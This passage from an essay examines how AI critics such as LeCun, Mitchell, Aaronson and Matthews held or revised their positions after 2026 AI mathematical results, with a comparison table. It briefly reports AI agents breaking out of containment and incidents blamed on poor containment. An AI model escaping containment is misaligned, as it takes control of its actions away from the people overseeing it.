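LeCun still holds that language models will not lead to human-level AI. In July 2026 he explained at the RAISE conference why he considers them a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). On October 12, six days after OpenAI released its hundreds of mathematical results, he said in Seoul that language models excel at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, whereas most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict (IT之家, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He expected the next breakthrough to come from world models, the approach his company is developing.

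LeCun pointed out that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, yet nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere. After the Riemann proof, Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, announced that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that an AI that still cannot drive is "une drôle de superintelligence" (a funny sort of superintelligence), as Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*.

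LeCun had already used the example of a teenager learning to drive in his 2022 position paper, so he was not inventing a new standard to escape an awkward result. It is one of the more stable tests any critic has offered. Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but they rely on far more training and preparation than a teenager needs. The example supports his claim that AI learns about the physical world inefficiently. It is weaker evidence that language models are a dead end, since a system could transform science and office work without being able to drive.

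On October 29, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study in which they claim that a small model with well-chosen training data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne*). If the result holds up, it would support LeCun's argument that size is a poor substitute for the right kind of training. Because he has a company to promote, replication by a group without that interest would make the evidence much stronger.

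An older claim of LeCun's, made to the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022, has held up less well. He said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000," would never learn that pushing a table also moves whatever is sitting on it. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. His example was about what a model could learn from text, and it turned out to be easier than he thought, though he can argue that describing the movement is different from understanding it. When he conceded in Seoul that models do well at code and mathematics, he showed that he follows their progress but did not name anything he had got wrong.

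LeCun's attitude to risk has not softened either. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun blames recent incidents involving AI agents on badly designed containment. This view is separate from his views on LLMs, and someone who expected rapid progress could share it.

Mitchell has less to retract, because she never predicted a wall. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026), she discussed why AI does not "think" or "reason" as people do, and how to measure it better. She was continuing the argument of her 2021 paper on the fallacies of AI researchers. A model could prove difficult theorems by a process unlike human thought, so the successes of 2026 do not refute her argument.

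She knew about Hofstadter's fears long before the public did and recorded them in her book, but she did not come to share them. Gwern takes this as a sign that she is unlikely to be persuaded. It is equally possible that she considered his reasons and found them weak, since they consisted largely of his own astonishment.

### Updates after the mathematical results

The people who most openly revised their views after the autumn's mathematical results were mostly not critics who had predicted a wall. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had revised his even before OpenAI's October results. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, from September 15, Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago he and many colleagues used to say they would worry about AI once they saw agents breaking out of containment and machines solving the most famous open problems in mathematics. He writes that both have since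 happened, so he now takes the danger seriously.

He contrasts this with a "neverending shell game," in which people deny that they ever doubted an achievement, then name another that would supposedly change their minds. He does not identify anyone who does this, so the passage describes a habit and is not evidence against a particular critic. His own case is a good example of the opposite, because he remembered a standard and accepted what followed when events met it.

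Forecasters also had to revise their estimates. Mowshowitz notes that as recently as July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s.

People can also change their minds too much. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who saw a market's odds that someone would settle P versus NP, another famous open problem, before 2028 rise from 5% to above 50% in about a week. That rise would be justified only if the Riemann proof was at least 19 times as likely if P versus NP was about to be settled as if it was not. Mowshowitz thought the original 5% was too low but called the new price an overreaction. A critic who changed their mind less that week could have been the better forecaster.

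### Matthews, a skeptic with little at stake

Dylan Matthews is a useful comparison because he was publicly wrong about AI but did not build a career on it. In 2015, as a journalist at Vox, he attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways to do good. He expected to hear about malaria nets, but most people wanted to discuss AI. He wrote an article warning that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting the movement from helping the poor.

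In his 2026 essay *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews writes that it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong." He blames two rules of thumb. He had assumed that if AI were going to matter so much, universities, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it, and he had distrusted any argument that required several leaps of imagination. He now treats a forecast of 30% annual economic growth with extreme skepticism rather than dismissing it outright, as he would have in 2015, and he gives more weight to people who worried about AI early.

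All three marks are clear, and his account of the error is more specific than anyone else's here. But he took 11 years to publish it, and by then his incentives had changed. He now works for the organization formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk. Admitting that its staff had been right was probably easier for him than it would have been for a columnist with skeptical readers. This does not make the admission insincere, and he discloses the job himself.

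Matthews's new rule of trusting a whole community also needs care. He supports it with forecasters who did well, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, a year now on course to reach $650 billion to $700 billion. But Taylor's collection includes forecasts for 2025 by others from similar circles that were much too optimistic. Matthews acknowledges that his method is blunt and mentions an earlier group of futurists whose predictions were badly wrong.

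### What the people who updated have in common

| Person | Names the earlier claim | Explains the error | Changes later forecasts | Had a test ready | Income tied to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | Yes | Yes | Yes, about exams | Yes, a bet | Very little |
| Chollet | Partly | Partly | Yes, about reasoning models | Yes, ARC | Some, through his company |
| Kambhampati | Yes | Partly, by treating o1 as a new kind of system | Partly | Yes, PlanBench | Little |
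| Hofstadter | Yes, in general terms | Yes | Yes | Not for LLMs | Little |
| Matthews | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Very little |
| Marcus, on Deep Research | Yes | No | No | No | Some |
| LeCun, on what text can teach | No | No | No | Yes, an example | Some, through his company |

Choosing a test beforehand seems to help critics change their minds. Caplan, Chollet and Kambhampati had each fixed their questions before the new model appeared, and all three reported their surprise within days or weeks. Hofstadter and Matthews had no such test and took years to change their public positions. But LeCun also gave a clear example in advance and did not return to it, so a test has limited use unless someone runs it and asks its author to respond.

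Both groups have used the systems directly, and Marcus has tried out language models as persistently as anyone. But Caplan and Kambhampati gave old and new models the same questions and counted the right answers, while Marcus usually looks for new questions that the latest model gets wrong.

Whether critics changed their minds is loosely related to how they earned their income. Most of those who did were professors whose salaries did not depend on AI falling short of expectations. Chollet is an exception, as he had more to lose and still spoke up quickly. The size of the claim may matter more. Caplan could admit he was wrong about a midterm without giving up anything he had taught about economics, while Marcus would have to reconsider a theory of the mind he has defended since the 1990s. Hofstadter did reconsider his own theory of the mind and found the experience miserable.

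These cases can suggest why critics change their minds, but they cannot test those explanations, because most were included for the very reason that the person visibly changed. That leaves few critics who did not change for comparison. Even a complete sample would be small. Suppose there were 12 prominent critics, six with little income at stake and six with more, and four of the first group and one of the second had changed their minds. If income made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 12% of the time.

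This section also misses people who changed their minds quietly. Without Mitchell's book and the 2023 interview, we would not know that Hofstadter, who called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless", had changed his.
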